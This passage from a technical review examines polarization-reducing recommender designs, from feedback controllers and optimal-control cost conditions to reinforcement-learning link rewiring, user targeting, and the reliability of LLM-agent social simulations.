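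The researchers set w to 1, which they say gives engagement and polarization equal importance, but the penalty is weak for users who prefer extreme posts. If a user follows the click formula above and sees posts at +1, moving their opinion from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.125 to the chance of a click and only 0.0625 to the penalty. The cost is lowest at 0.75, so a controller that could place the user anywhere would choose that opinion, which is well outside the penalty-free range. With w = 5, it would choose 0.55.

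The controller uses online feedback optimization, a method that improves a system's resting state by repeatedly adjusting the input and measuring the response. Each adjustment follows the gradient, which shows how the cost would respond to a small change in each feed:

new feed = old feed − step size × gradient

If the result falls outside the range from −1 to +1, the controller uses the nearest end.

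A change to Ann's feed affects the cost directly, through her clicks on the new posts, and indirectly, by moving the opinions of Ann and everyone she influences. Suppose Ann and Ben have opinions of 0.37 and −0.19 and extreme feeds, and the controller lowers the stance of Ann's feed by 0.1. If polarization is the sum of squared opinions, Ann's part falls by 0.019, but Ben's rises by 0.005 because his opinion moves further from zero. A controller that ignored the link between them would overestimate the reduction in polarization by more than a third.

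The controller calculates the gradient from people's opinions, who influences whom and what makes each user click. A platform observes none of these directly, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate all three.

A small neural network estimates opinions from clicks. If a user follows the formula above and clicks on 80% of posts at +1, the user's opinion is 0.6. With 60 observations, that estimate has a typical error of about 0.1. Using posts at +0.5 would increase the error to about 0.25. Neutral posts provide no information about opinion, because users who follow the formula click on half of them regardless of their opinion. The controller therefore learns less about these users as the feed becomes more moderate.

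The network also receives the stances shown to everyone else, since those stances affect a user's opinion indirectly. This extra input makes the network's accuracy in the simulation hard to interpret. If inner opinions are the same during training and use, as they appear to be, the feeds alone determine where opinions settle. The network could then estimate opinions well while learning little from the clicks.

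The paper describes the controller as relying solely on clicks, but this is true only once it is running. To train the network, the researchers show every simulated user a fixed random stance for 100 steps, record the clicks and then obtain a rating of each user's opinion. They use 500 such examples, 375 for training and 125 for testing, which requires 7,500 ratings for 15 users.

A Kalman filter estimates who influences whom. This standard tool keeps a running estimate of a hidden quantity and corrects it after each noisy measurement, correcting more when the measurements are more reliable. If Ben's estimated opinion rises whenever the stance of Ann's feed rises, the filter estimates that Ann's feed influences Ben. The filter can't separate the effects of feeds that always move together, so the controller adds small random changes to the feeds during the first fifth of the run. For 15 users,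 the filter has to estimate 15 × 15 = 225 effects, and for a million users it would have to estimate a trillion. The researchers leave more efficient methods for large networks to future work.

A second neural network predicts clicks from a user's opinion and a post's stance. To estimate how a slightly different post would affect clicks, the controller changes the stance input by 0.1 and compares the predictions, instead of testing the change on users.

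### What the proof guarantees

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that their controller approaches a feed that no small change would improve. They assume that opinions converge quickly to a single resting point whenever the feeds stay fixed, and that this point changes smoothly with the feeds. They also assume that click behaviour is smooth, that opinions can be estimated from clicks and feeds together to within a limited error, that the random noise is well behaved, and that the feeds vary enough for the filter to learn from them.

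Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient (adjusted for the limits on stances) stays below a bound. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of updates. The rest comes from estimation errors and random changes to the feeds, so more updates alone don't remove it. The controller may also end up near a local optimum that isn't the best one. The theorem doesn't guarantee low polarization, because the optimum itself may be polarized when w is small.

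The controller also has to act slowly, keeping each feed at one stance for 60 steps so that opinions can settle and enough clicks accumulate. The simulation runs for 25,000 steps, which would take 68 years if each step were a day. Collecting the training data would take another 137 years. Shorter steps would help only if people's opinions also settled faster.

### With and without the network

In the simulation, eight of the 15 users follow the click formula above and so prefer extreme posts on their own side. The other seven prefer posts close to their own opinion and click with probability ½ + ½e^(−4(x − r)²). A user of this second type with opinion 0.2 always clicks on posts at 0.2 but on only 54% of posts at +1, so a moderate feed can keep these users fully engaged.

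Raising w reduced polarization with little loss of engagement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute this to the mix of users and expect a larger loss if everyone preferred extreme posts. The result therefore depends heavily on the mix the researchers chose.

The full controller achieved about 1.3% more engagement and 9.3% lower polarization cost than a version that ignores the network. This comparison may overstate the value of knowing the network, because the simpler version also used fixed values for users' responses to their own feeds instead of learning them. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with different random clicks and changes to the feeds, but describe only one network of 15 people.

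De Pasquale and colleagues point out that diversifying each person's feed may have little effect on a population whose members mostly talk to like-minded people. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), which also extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model, finds that balancing diversity with personalization counteracts opinion clustering.

The size of any effect probably varies between populations. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated a large population with another set of equations and found that some starting distributions of opinion polarize more easily than others. Many content stances had little effect on opinions, while viral content reduced polarization.

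### When the objective itself is unsafe

The click-based controller keeps every stance between −1 and +1, so its cost can't fall without limit. Mariano and Frasca have studied what happens without these bounds, beginning with *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (March 2026). In their model, opinions change continuously, and a user's view on one topic can influence their view on another. The controller chooses feeds that minimise the total cost over an unlimited future. In July they added a penalty for mismatch between post and reader in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*.

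For one user and one topic, the cost at each moment is the sum of these terms:

| Term | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −EN × x × r | Rewards posts on the user's own side |
| Polarization | P × x² | Penalises opinions far from neutral |
| Drift from baseline | D × (x − baseline)² | Penalises moving users from where they would settle without the recommender |
| Effort | EX × r² | Penalises posts far from neutral |
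| Mismatch | C × (r − x)² | Penalises posts far from the user's current opinion |

Another term penalises large differences between the feeds of connected users. The drift term would have penalised PolicySim's policy for moving its simulated population towards one side.

The cost is well-posed in Mariano and Frasca's sense if

D + P + C > (EN + 2C)² / (4(EX + C))

For a single user whose baseline is zero, the condition follows from collecting the terms:

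cost = (D + P + C)x² − (EN + 2C)xr + (EX + C)r²

For a given opinion x, this is lowest when r = (EN + 2C)x / (2(EX + C)). Substituting that r leaves x² times a coefficient, which is the left side of the condition minus the right. If the coefficient is positive, a more extreme opinion is worse for the platform even when the controller chooses the best post for that opinion. If it is negative, extreme opinions can benefit the platform.

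When there are many users with different weights, the condition uses the least favourable weights. Meeting it then guarantees that the cost is well-posed, but some costs that fail it are also well-posed. If all users have the same weights, the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

If D, P, C and EX are all 0.5, the left side is 1.5. The condition holds with an engagement weight of 1, which makes the right side 1, but fails with a weight of 2, which makes it 2.25. At that weight, raising P to 1.5 increases the left side to 2.5, so the condition holds again.

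These numbers directly affect the controller's reward from an extreme user. If a user has a neutral inner opinion that pulls half as strongly as the feed does, the controller has to show posts at 1.5x to hold the user at opinion x. Its net reward per unit of time is then −0.75x² in the first case, +0.75x² in the second, and −0.25x² in the third. In the second case, the reward is therefore positive for any non-neutral opinion and grows as the opinion becomes more extreme.

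When a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but problems don't necessarily follow. If the same person's inner opinion pulled twice as strongly as the feed, holding their opinion at x would require posts at 3x. The cost would be 1.5x² even with the engagement weight of 2, so the best policy would still bring the opinion back to neutral.

The mismatch penalty provides little protection because, when expanded, it contains the term −2Cxr, which rewards agreement in the same way as engagement does. With the other weights at 0.5, the highest safe engagement weight is 1.41 without a mismatch penalty and 1.45 with C at 0.5. This limit never exceeds 1.5, however large C becomes.

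### How an optimal feed can fail

Mariano and Frasca construct examples of several failures outside the safe region. In one, a best policy exists but lets some opinions grow without limit. In another, the controller shows posts more than twice as extreme as the user's current opinion. The engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties, so the total cost is zero, the lowest value possible, even though the opinion grows without limit.

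Sometimes no best policy exists. In one example, a user's opinion starts at 1 and would fade quickly under a neutral feed. If the controller always shows posts 2.9 times as extreme as the opinion, the opinion fades slowly and the total cost is −0.95. At 2.99 times, the total cost is −0.995. Moving the multiplier closer to 3 brings the cost closer to −1, but at exactly 3 the opinion stops fading and the total cost jumps to zero.

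Non-zero inner opinions can cause further problems. In an example with ten users and two topics, the average opinion on the first topic grows without limit while the differences between users stay bounded. A platform that monitored only the standard deviation would not detect this growth. In another case, no constant correction to the feed can offset the steady push from the inner opinions, so the usual method yields no controller.

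Real stances have limits, so no post can be 2.9 times as extreme as someone who already holds the most extreme view. On a real platform, these diverging opinions would presumably collect at the ends of the scale. This would still defeat the controller's purpose, and the platform might not notice the flaw in its objective because nothing would visibly diverge.

In September, Mariano and Frasca studied the safe region in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. In this region, the designer first calculates the best resting point for opinions and then a rule that steers them towards it. The theory guarantees that opinions reach that point.

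The best rule generally sets each person's feed using everyone's opinions, which is impractical on a large network. The researchers therefore designed versions that use only the opinions of a user's own group and the groups directly linked to it. In a simulation with 20 users and three topics, opinions under these versions settled at the same point as under the full controller but took different paths to it. The engagement weight was 0.6, and the condition allowed values up to almost 2.9, so the simulation doesn't show how the controllers behave near that limit.

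These designs need far more information than the click-based controller. They assume the platform knows every user's current opinion, the strength of every link and how strongly each user holds to their inner opinion. Mariano and Frasca acknowledge that a platform would have to estimate these values and that they may change over time.

### Neutral opinions as the goal

All of these controllers that penalise polarization measure it by distance from neutral, so someone with a firm, well-considered view counts as polarized. The effort penalty in Mariano and Frasca's design also favours neutral opinions, because it counts a neutral feed as no effort even though such a feed pulls opinions towards zero in their equations.

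This pull can be strong under the simulation's own weights. The first group's inner opinion on the first topic is 0.65, and it pulls 0.3 times as strongly as the feed. For one such user without neighbours or other topics, a neutral feed would lower the opinion to 0.15. The controller's best resting point is 0.32, less than half the inner opinion, despite the penalty for drift. Removing the polarization penalty raises it only to 0.36, so most of the moderation comes from other terms, mainly the effort term.

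Mariano and Frasca also assume that engagement comes from agreement. If a user at 0.8 angrily clicks on a post at −0.8, their formula counts the exchange as lost engagement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' controller learns click behaviour from data and could perhaps learn that some users click in anger, but the simulation contains no such users. The researchers list repulsion from opposing content as a subject for future work.

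None of the objectives rewards contact between users with opposing views. A controller could reach its target by giving everyone neutral posts, without any user seeing the other side's arguments. The mismatch penalty even discourages showing users opposing views, since it is largest when the opinions of a post and its reader are furthest apart.

These controllers also leave out toxicity. If replies became more abusive as the distance between a post's stance and the reader's grew, the mismatch penalty would partly act as a toxicity penalty. But it would penalise a polite opposing post as much as an insulting one, because the controllers choose only a stance for each user. A separate ranker would have to find a civil post with that stance.

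## Learning which connections to add and which users to target

The controllers just described adjust the stance of each person's feed and treat the network as fixed. A platform can also intervene in the network itself by suggesting an account from another group, replacing one "watch next" link with another, or focusing on a few people whose opinions reach many others. A new link can affect people who never see it, because those who do see it influence their friends.

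It is hard to find changes that work well together. Two users may each be a good target, but if they have the same friends, reaching the second adds little once the platform has reached the first. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten users out of 1,000. Several of the problems below are also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Engineers often choose connections and users greedily, making the change that helps most now and then looking for the next one. This can miss a change that helps only in combination with later ones. Reinforcement learning might find it, because it scores a choice partly by the results that follow.

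### Extra exposures between interest communities

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Breaking Filter Bubble*. They built a graph with users and items as nodes and a link for each interaction between a user and an item. They then used standard software to divide the graph into communities, which have many links inside them and few to the rest of the graph. The data came from Gowalla, where people checked in at places they visited, and the business-review site Yelp.

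Recommenders seem to make these communities more closed. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, found that 78% of Gowalla users' past interactions were with items in their own community, but 90% of standard models' top 20 recommendations came from that community.

Li and colleagues simulated the feedback loop between a recommender and its users. A graph neural network represents each user and item as a list of numbers that also reflects its neighbours. A reinforcement learner uses these lists to pick a few extra exposures between communities and adds them to the ordinary recommendations. The goal is to break up isolated communities without making the recommendations less accurate. In the simulations, Li and colleagues found fewer or smaller isolated communities, with accuracy about the same or better.

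These communities group users by taste or habit, and the method doesn't require different communities to disagree about anything. A community in check-in data may be mostly the residents of one city, so a new link between communities could be a recommendation of a Stockholm café to someone in Texas. On a political network, the same software might separate football fans from gardeners. A platform would need to know each user's political stance to tell whether an extra exposure crossed a political divide.

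### Rewiring "watch next" links

*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats videos as nodes and recommendations as links. It gives each radical video a segregation score, the expected number of clicks before a viewer who follows links at random reaches a video that isn't radical. A greedy heuristic then replaces a few links to lower the highest of these scores while keeping the recommendations relevant.

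Coupette and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* that this score can be misleading. If every radical video led straight to a harmless one and vice versa, the segregation score would be 1, the lowest possible, but half of what the viewer watched would be radical. Their algorithm, Gamine, instead reduces total exposure to harmful content.

Gamine also uses a greedy algorithm, and it would be hard for a learner to beat. Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, but under assumptions that Coupette and colleagues consider realistic, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in exposure. On YouTube graphs with several hundred thousand links, they halved exposure with 100 replacements, and the new recommendations were at most 5% less relevant than the old ones.

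Berjawi (2025), in *Cybersecurity and Cyber Intelligence Measures for Monitoring, Preventing, and Mitigating Radicalization Pathways*, trained a reinforcement learner for the same task. Its state is the current graph, and its action replaces a link between two radical videos with a link from the first to a neutral video. The reward is computed from simulated viewers who start at radical videos and follow links at random until they have reached three neutral ones. Each viewer's score is the share of a video's recommendations that lead to radical content, averaged over the videos on the viewer's path.

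Suppose a path has four videos with shares of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the viewer's score is 0.4. If each video has ten recommendations and the learner replaces one radical link from the first video, that video's share drops to 0.7 and the score for the same path drops to 0.375. The reward is the drop in the score averaged over all viewers. The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward each possible action will eventually bring.

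Berjawi tested it on YouTube graphs of up to 100,536 videos and on graphs of news articles, where an article counted as "radical" if the source data marked it as unreliable. The score fell by about 70% after 50 replacements on YouTube graphs with five or ten recommendations per video, and by about the same amount after 30 on the news graphs. Even in the smallest YouTube graph, which has 119,112 links, 50 replacements change only 0.04% of the links, so a drop this large must depend on the simulated viewers passing through very few videos.

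It is less clear whether learning justified the extra effort. Fabbri and colleagues' heuristic lowered the score faster than the learner for the first 25 to 30 replacements, then levelled off. On the YouTube graphs with the longest recommendation lists, the learner's reduction was about 20% greater after 100 replacements, but the heuristic kept its lead on two mid-sized graphs. Berjawi reports significant improvements over the heuristic on four of six YouTube graphs at 50 replacements. However, the heuristic seems to have been ahead on one of those four, so the significant difference there may be in its favour.

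The comparison also favored the learner, because it was judged on the score it had been trained to lower, while the heuristic was designed to lower a different one. The heuristic is also meant to keep recommendations relevant, but the learner's reward has no term for relevance. Berjawi did not test the learner against Gamine. Berjawi describes engagement as stable after rewiring but warns that real people may respond differently from the synthetic viewers used in the thesis.

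### When a short-sighted recommender strands users

Chochlakis's (2025) Technical University of Crete thesis, *Using Recommendations to Reduce Opinion Polarization in Social Networks*, gives a clearer reason to plan ahead. It simulates 50 users in two camps, centred on stances of −0.5 and +0.5, with few connections between the camps. At each step, one random user comes online. The recommender has access to everyone's opinion and who is online, and chooses whose post to show.

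The post has an effect only if the reader follows its author and the two hold opinions at most 0.5 apart. The reader then moves most of the way towards the author. For example, a reader at 0.6 who sees a post at 0.3 moves to 0.345. The reward is the distance the reader moves towards neutral, or −0.05 if the post has no effect. The recommender wins when the average distance from neutral falls to 0.25. It loses if a gap of more than 0.5 opens between two groups, because neither group can then influence the other.

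A deep Q-network that considered only the next reward won about 80% of the time, with results ranging from 55% to 100% across ten networks. Versions with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99 won about 97% of the time. The short-sighted version tends to lose because it pulls some users to the centre and leaves others with nobody close enough to influence them. It also did worst with 100 users.

This recommender can make progress without putting opponents in contact. Members of opposite camps start about 1.0 apart, so an opposing post usually has no effect and brings the recommender a penalty of 0.05. It does better by showing users people on their own side who are more moderate, at least until the camps have moved closer together.

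### PACIFIER: neutralising users one at a time

*PACIFIER* (Liao, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) trains a learner to choose users rather than posts or links. Its simulation uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model and measures polarization as the average squared distance of expressed opinions from neutral (0). At each step the learner picks one user to neutralise. In one version of the task, this sets the user's inner opinion to 0, but friends can still pull the expressed opinion away. In another, it fixes the expressed opinion at 0.

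Take three people in a row, each connected only to the person beside them, all with an inner opinion of +1. They give equal weight to their own inner opinion and to each friend. At the start everyone expresses +1, so polarization is 1. Neutralising one person lowers it to the following levels:

| Person neutralised | Inner opinion set to 0 | Expressed opinion fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.46 | 0.17 |
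| End | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The choice of person hardly matters for inner opinions, but for expressed opinions, picking the middle person leaves half as much polarization as picking someone at the end.

Finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard in both versions. Liao and colleagues also account for order by scoring the area under the polarization curve. They divide the polarization after each step by the starting level, then average over the steps. If three steps take polarization from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is (0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25)/3 = 0.375. A sequence that goes from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.58, which is worse.

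The learner's state contains the network, each user's original and current opinions, and which users it has already chosen. Its reward after each choice is minus the remaining polarization, divided by the number of users. The researchers trained a greedy version, which predicts only the next reward, and a reinforcement-learning version, which predicts the undiscounted sum of future rewards. During training, the simulation recalculates everyone's opinion after each choice. The trained model instead selects the whole sequence from the starting opinions, which saves a great deal of computation.

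All the training networks were synthetic and had between 18 and 50 users, in two camps with few links between them. The tests included 15 Twitter networks with 2,111 to 155,599 users. Getting a policy to work on networks thousands of times larger than those it trained on is a considerable technical result. But Liao and colleagues kept only networks that started out strongly polarized under their model, and they assigned each user a stance of +1 or −1 based on which camp the user was in, without using anything the users wrote. The largest network consists of retweets about Mother's Day, and others concern One Direction, *Jurassic World*, or political subjects such as a leaders' debate.

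### Where planning ahead helped

Reinforcement learning improved on the greedy version in these cases:

| Intervention | Networks | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Removing users | Twitter | 37.69% |
| Fixing expressed opinions, at a different cost per user | Twitter | 30.92% |
| Removing users | Synthetic | 10.56% |
| Fixing expressed opinions | Synthetic | 2.80% |

In the last case, the advantage grew from zero on networks of 30–50 users to 6.99% on networks of 400–500. Liao and colleagues report no comparable advantage for neutralising inner opinions. The gain from removing users makes sense, because each removal changes the network for later removals.

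The largest figure, a 37.69% improvement over the greedy version, is partly due to a weak baseline. When removing users from the Twitter networks, the reinforcement-learning version of PACIFIER beat PageRank, a simple measure of how well connected someone is, by only 19.2%, which implies that the greedy version did worse than PageRank. This comparison is rough because both figures are averages of percentages across networks. A platform that already ranked users by PageRank would gain about half of the 37.69% improvement.

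An older analytical method still did best at neutralising inner opinions, by 7.4% on the ten networks small enough for it to handle. PACIFIER beat PageRank by 21.1% at fixing expressed opinions.

A stronger baseline is an exhaustive greedy search, which tries every remaining user at each step and recalculates all opinions each time. On small synthetic networks, this search was slightly better than PACIFIER at neutralising users by either method, but PACIFIER was better at removing them, scoring 0.23 against 0.285 (lower is better). PACIFIER was also about 600 times as fast on networks of around 450 users, and it took about 89 seconds on the largest Twitter network. The main benefit of learning for neutralising users is therefore speed, and planning ahead found clearly better choices only for removing them.

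### From neutral users to a real feed

A ranker cannot set a person's opinion to neutral. PACIFIER takes its two neutralising tasks from 2017 work by Matakos and colleagues, and Chochlakis objects that this work identifies whom to make neutral without explaining how.

Hiding a user's posts doesn't have the same effect as fixing their expressed opinion at neutral. In the three-person example, fixing the middle person's expressed opinion at 0 brings both friends down to 0.5, but hiding that person's posts leaves both friends at 1 because they hear from nobody else. The benefit in the model comes from friends hearing neutral opinions, and a platform can't make someone write neutral posts.

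A recommender could still use PACIFIER's ranking to decide whom to reach first with well-chosen opposing posts. But the ranking assumes that every attempt succeeds completely, and well-connected partisans may be especially hard to persuade. If a post moved such a person 2% of the way to neutral and an ordinary user 20%, the ordinary user might be the better target. The version with costs could account for some of this if the platform could estimate how hard each person is to persuade.

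Reinforcement learning had its largest advantage in removing users, which a platform can do by closing their accounts. The policy would choose accounts for their effect on a polarization score, whether or not their owners had broken any rule. Removed users also drop out of the average, so measured polarization can fall even if no remaining user changes their mind.

The rewards used by Berjawi, Chochlakis, and Liao and colleagues contain no term for toxicity, and Li and colleagues assess their method by community structure and accuracy. In PACIFIER's simulation, users have opinions but write no messages, so a toxicity classifier would have nothing to score. A platform that adapted these methods would need to predict how abusive the replies across each proposed link would be, and penalise or limit the predicted abuse. Rasmussen and colleagues found that hostile users on X have larger followings,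 so without such a penalty or limit, a learner that favours well-connected users could also favour hostile ones.

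## How far simulated users can be trusted

The results for PolicySim's bandit, the network learners and the controllers all come from simulated users. A learned policy can exploit a simulator's mistakes, and one likely mistake is making users too polite.

Suppose a ranker with PolicySim's reward can show a reader a post by an author at the opposite extreme, 2 points away on the stance scale, or by a more moderate opponent, 1 point away. On the real platform, replies would have a toxicity of 0.18 for the extreme author and 0.06 for the moderate one. The rewards would be 1 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.28 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.38, so the ranker should choose the moderate author. If simulated users are only a third as toxic as real ones, the rewards in simulation become 0.76 and 0.46, and the ranker learns to choose the extreme author. Its developers would expect replies with a toxicity of 0.06, but on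 the real platform the toxicity would be 0.18.

Simulated rewards can mislead the learner even when their errors average out to zero. Suppose 100 kinds of pairing all have a true reward of 0.30, but the simulated rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 100 will then appear to have a reward of about 0.55, and the learner will favour it. Longer training doesn't help if the simulated users give the same unrealistic reaction every time.

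### Simulated and real toxicity

Some agents are about a third as toxic as people. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had GPT-5.2 agents continue 120 Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The human comments had an average toxicity of 0.108, compared with 0.028 for agents without a profile and 0.035 for agents with profiles modelled on real users' writing. The profiles cut the average comment from 79 words to 36, close to the human average of 34, so agents can write at a realistic length and still be far less toxic than people. Agents that read 25 human comments before joining in were only about 0.01 more toxic than agents that read none. Few of these threads were probably political, and the gap may be different in political arguments.

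Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested nine open models on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy, and with 70–80% accuracy after the researchers tuned the models to sound more human. Guessing would give 50%. For nearly every model, toxicity was among the features that best separated its replies from human ones. Persona descriptions and fine-tuning on real posts did not reliably help, and models trained to follow instructions did worse than versions without that training. PolicySim's agents combine all three, but this test covers only the wording of replies, not whether agents choose to reply, like a post or do nothing.

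An obvious remedy is a model without safety training. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, used one to simulate the technology section of Voat, a defunct forum similar to Reddit. They ran the simulation 30 times and compared it with 30 separate months of real data:

| Average toxicity | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
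| Comments | 0.161 | about 0.20 |
| Everything posted | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The agents were too abusive overall but too polite in their replies, which a penalty on cross-viewpoint contact would measure. A developer who looked only at the overall average might tone the agents down and make the replies even less realistic. Toxicity also depends heavily on what the designers tell the agents. In a smaller test, agents with neutral personas were 47% less toxic.

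Agents can also exaggerate. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, modelled agents on 1,186 real X users and had them reply to the same political posts those users had answered during the 2024 US election campaign. When agents running on the DeepSeek model were told only to play a Republican, about 45% of their replies leaned Republican. When they were also given the user's profile and a sample of past posts, the share rose to 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The added history also made the agents' language more toxic.

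A population of such agents would contain too few neutral people and too many opponents, so a policy could earn reward for contact that would not happen among real users. Simulated toxicity can be too high or too low depending on the model, the instructions and the type of post, so multiplying every score by a fixed factor would not correct the error.

### Replies across political camps

Even if a simulation got average toxicity right, it would also need to reproduce how particular groups treat each other to be useful for a policy that chooses whom to bring together. Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, using tweets about Italy's 2022 election. They simulated 100 agents for 21 days and drew each agent's coalition, activity and usual toxicity from the real data. They ran the simulation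 ten times for each of eight combinations of language model, starting network and recommender. Both language models were uncensored.

For each simulation run, the researchers calculated what share of its replies each of four coalitions sent to each coalition, then correlated these shares with the real ones. The median correlation reached 0.85 for replies within a coalition under the better recommender. Medians rarely exceeded 0.6 for replies across coalitions, and a later passage of the paper gives their range as 0.17 to 0.4.

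The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems because each run has only four within-coalition shares. With four pairs of numbers, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the twelve cross-coalition shares, 0.58 is enough. About 91% of the within-coalition correlations were not significant, compared with 66% of those across coalitions. The agents' coalitions also matched the real ones in relative size, so some agreement could arise even if the agents replied at random.

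A correlation also doesn't show whether the simulation reproduces the amount of contact. If three real groups sent 2%, 4% and 6% of their replies to opponents and the simulated groups sent 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation would be perfect, although the simulated users replied to opponents five times as often. A platform that used this simulation to decide whether cross-viewpoint contact is rare enough to need promoting would greatly overestimate how common it is.

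Simulated toxicity matched real toxicity less well. Composta and colleagues compared the 95th percentile of toxicity, the score that only the most toxic 5% of replies exceed. About 98% of the correlations within coalitions and 97% of those across them were not significant. In one example, simulated toxicity between some pairs of coalitions was far too high or too low. A policy trained in the simulation could therefore learn to bring together two groups that get on only there.

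The agents' opinions also drifted towards neutral whichever model, network or recommender the researchers used. A before-and-after comparison in this simulator would therefore make almost any policy appear to reduce polarization. Developers would have to compare runs with and without the policy to measure its effect.

### What ordinary recommendations do to simulated opinions

In another simulator, opinions moved away from neutral without any recommender. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users with about five contacts each. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post about remote work, and a language model determined how each reader's opinion changed. The researchers compared two kinds of recommendation. One added 200 permanent links to the network before the run, and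 the other showed each post to four extra readers. The researchers selected the new contacts or readers either by shared contacts alone or by a method that also favoured similar opinions.

All four combinations raised polarization, which the study measures as the variance of opinion (the square of σ). The baseline ended at 0.64, and the increases ranged from 0.05, for new links between people with shared contacts, to 0.12, for extra readers with similar opinions. The average network showed the same general pattern whether the recommender changed people's connections or only their feeds.

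But the recommendations also increased how much users read. Adding 200 links gives each of the 100 users four more contacts on average, so under either kind of recommendation a typical post reached about nine people instead of five. Over 200 steps, users saw roughly 1,800 posts in total, compared with 1,000 in the baseline. Each exposure could change an opinion, and opinions in this simulation tended to move apart.

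The researchers therefore stopped each run with recommendations once it had produced as many exposures as the baseline, which took 113 steps on average. Polarization was then 0.68 to 0.72, so the increase had shrunk to between 0.04 and 0.08. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, about 0.15, although comparing runs that began with the same network removes some of that variation. The matched comparison is better for judging whether the choice of readers matters, but the original comparison is closer to the total effect for a platform whose recommender makes people read more.

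Neither method was designed to reach opponents, and the simulated users accepted every link and read every post. The results therefore cover conventional recommendations and don't show what would happen under a policy that rewards disagreement.

The researchers also examined how the language models changed opinions, and found behaviour that a learner could exploit. After a message from the opposing side, agents became more convinced of their own view in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. Across a balanced set of messages, GPT-4.1-mini moved opinions by an average of 0.022 in favour of remote work, and DeepSeek by 0.029 against it. A bias of this size could matter after many exposures and may help explain one-sided drifts like PolicySim's, although that study used a different model and topic.

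The agents reacted to tone, which equation-based opinion models usually leave out. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its stance, agents who disagreed with it moved towards its author by an average of 0.06, down from 0.23. Simulations like this could help separate the effect of an opposing view from the effect of an insult, if real readers respond similarly.

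A simulation's length can also affect its conclusion. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulated 500 users with opinion equations instead of language models. Each user moves towards posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignores the rest. Users may also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow someone whose recommended post they agree with. If opinions change slowly enough, users form like-minded groups before those groups have moved far apart. Ranking posts by similarity of opinion encouraged this sequence when opinion change and refollowing were about equally strong.

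A short test that tracked only opinions could miss the early separation. Nearly all the runs that segregated first still ended in consensus when users could not repost, but a substantial share ended up polarized when they could. Composta and colleagues saw almost no unfollowing in 21 simulated days and warn that the recommender's full effects may not have appeared. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their model on real data. Their simulated users ignore distant opinions, so the model can't show whether exposure to those opinions would persuade or provoke anyone.

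### Six reforms on a simulated platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested reforms that platforms might adopt. They created 500 agents from profiles in a US election survey and ran them on GPT-4o-mini for 10,000 steps. Agents could post about news, repost and follow each other. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the agent followed and half from strangers, with a preference for posts that had many reposts.

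The agents soon split along party lines. The study's index of partisan following averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means that only about 8% of links crossed between groups. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than others. The reforms had these effects:

| Reform | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Attention much more evenly spread; partisan users gained more influence |
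| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat more evenly spread; partisan following unchanged |
| Boost posts from the other party | Little effect on any measure |
| Favour posts that score highly for reasoning and empathy | Partisan users lost much of their advantage; cross-party links rose to about 13%; attention slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting; network structure largely unchanged |
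| Hide user biographies | Little effect on network structure |

Boosting opposing posts increased agents' exposure to them, but agents still mostly engaged with their own side. The fourth reform is a form of bridging ranking that uses a post's text, whereas Törnberg and colleagues' rule uses who liked it, so a poor result for one would not rule out the other.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media more than in its algorithms. Their results support this better for partisan following, which no reform changed much, than for unequal attention, much of which was caused by the ranking rule in their simulation. Their standard platform favours posts with many reposts. Removing that preference cut the Gini coefficient of followers from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means all users have equally many followers and 1 means one user has them all.

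The study describes the effects as upper bounds because the reforms were more extreme than a company would be likely to adopt. That is true only if real users would respond no more strongly than the simulated users. The study measured who followed and reposted whom, but not whether opinions changed or conversations became more abusive.

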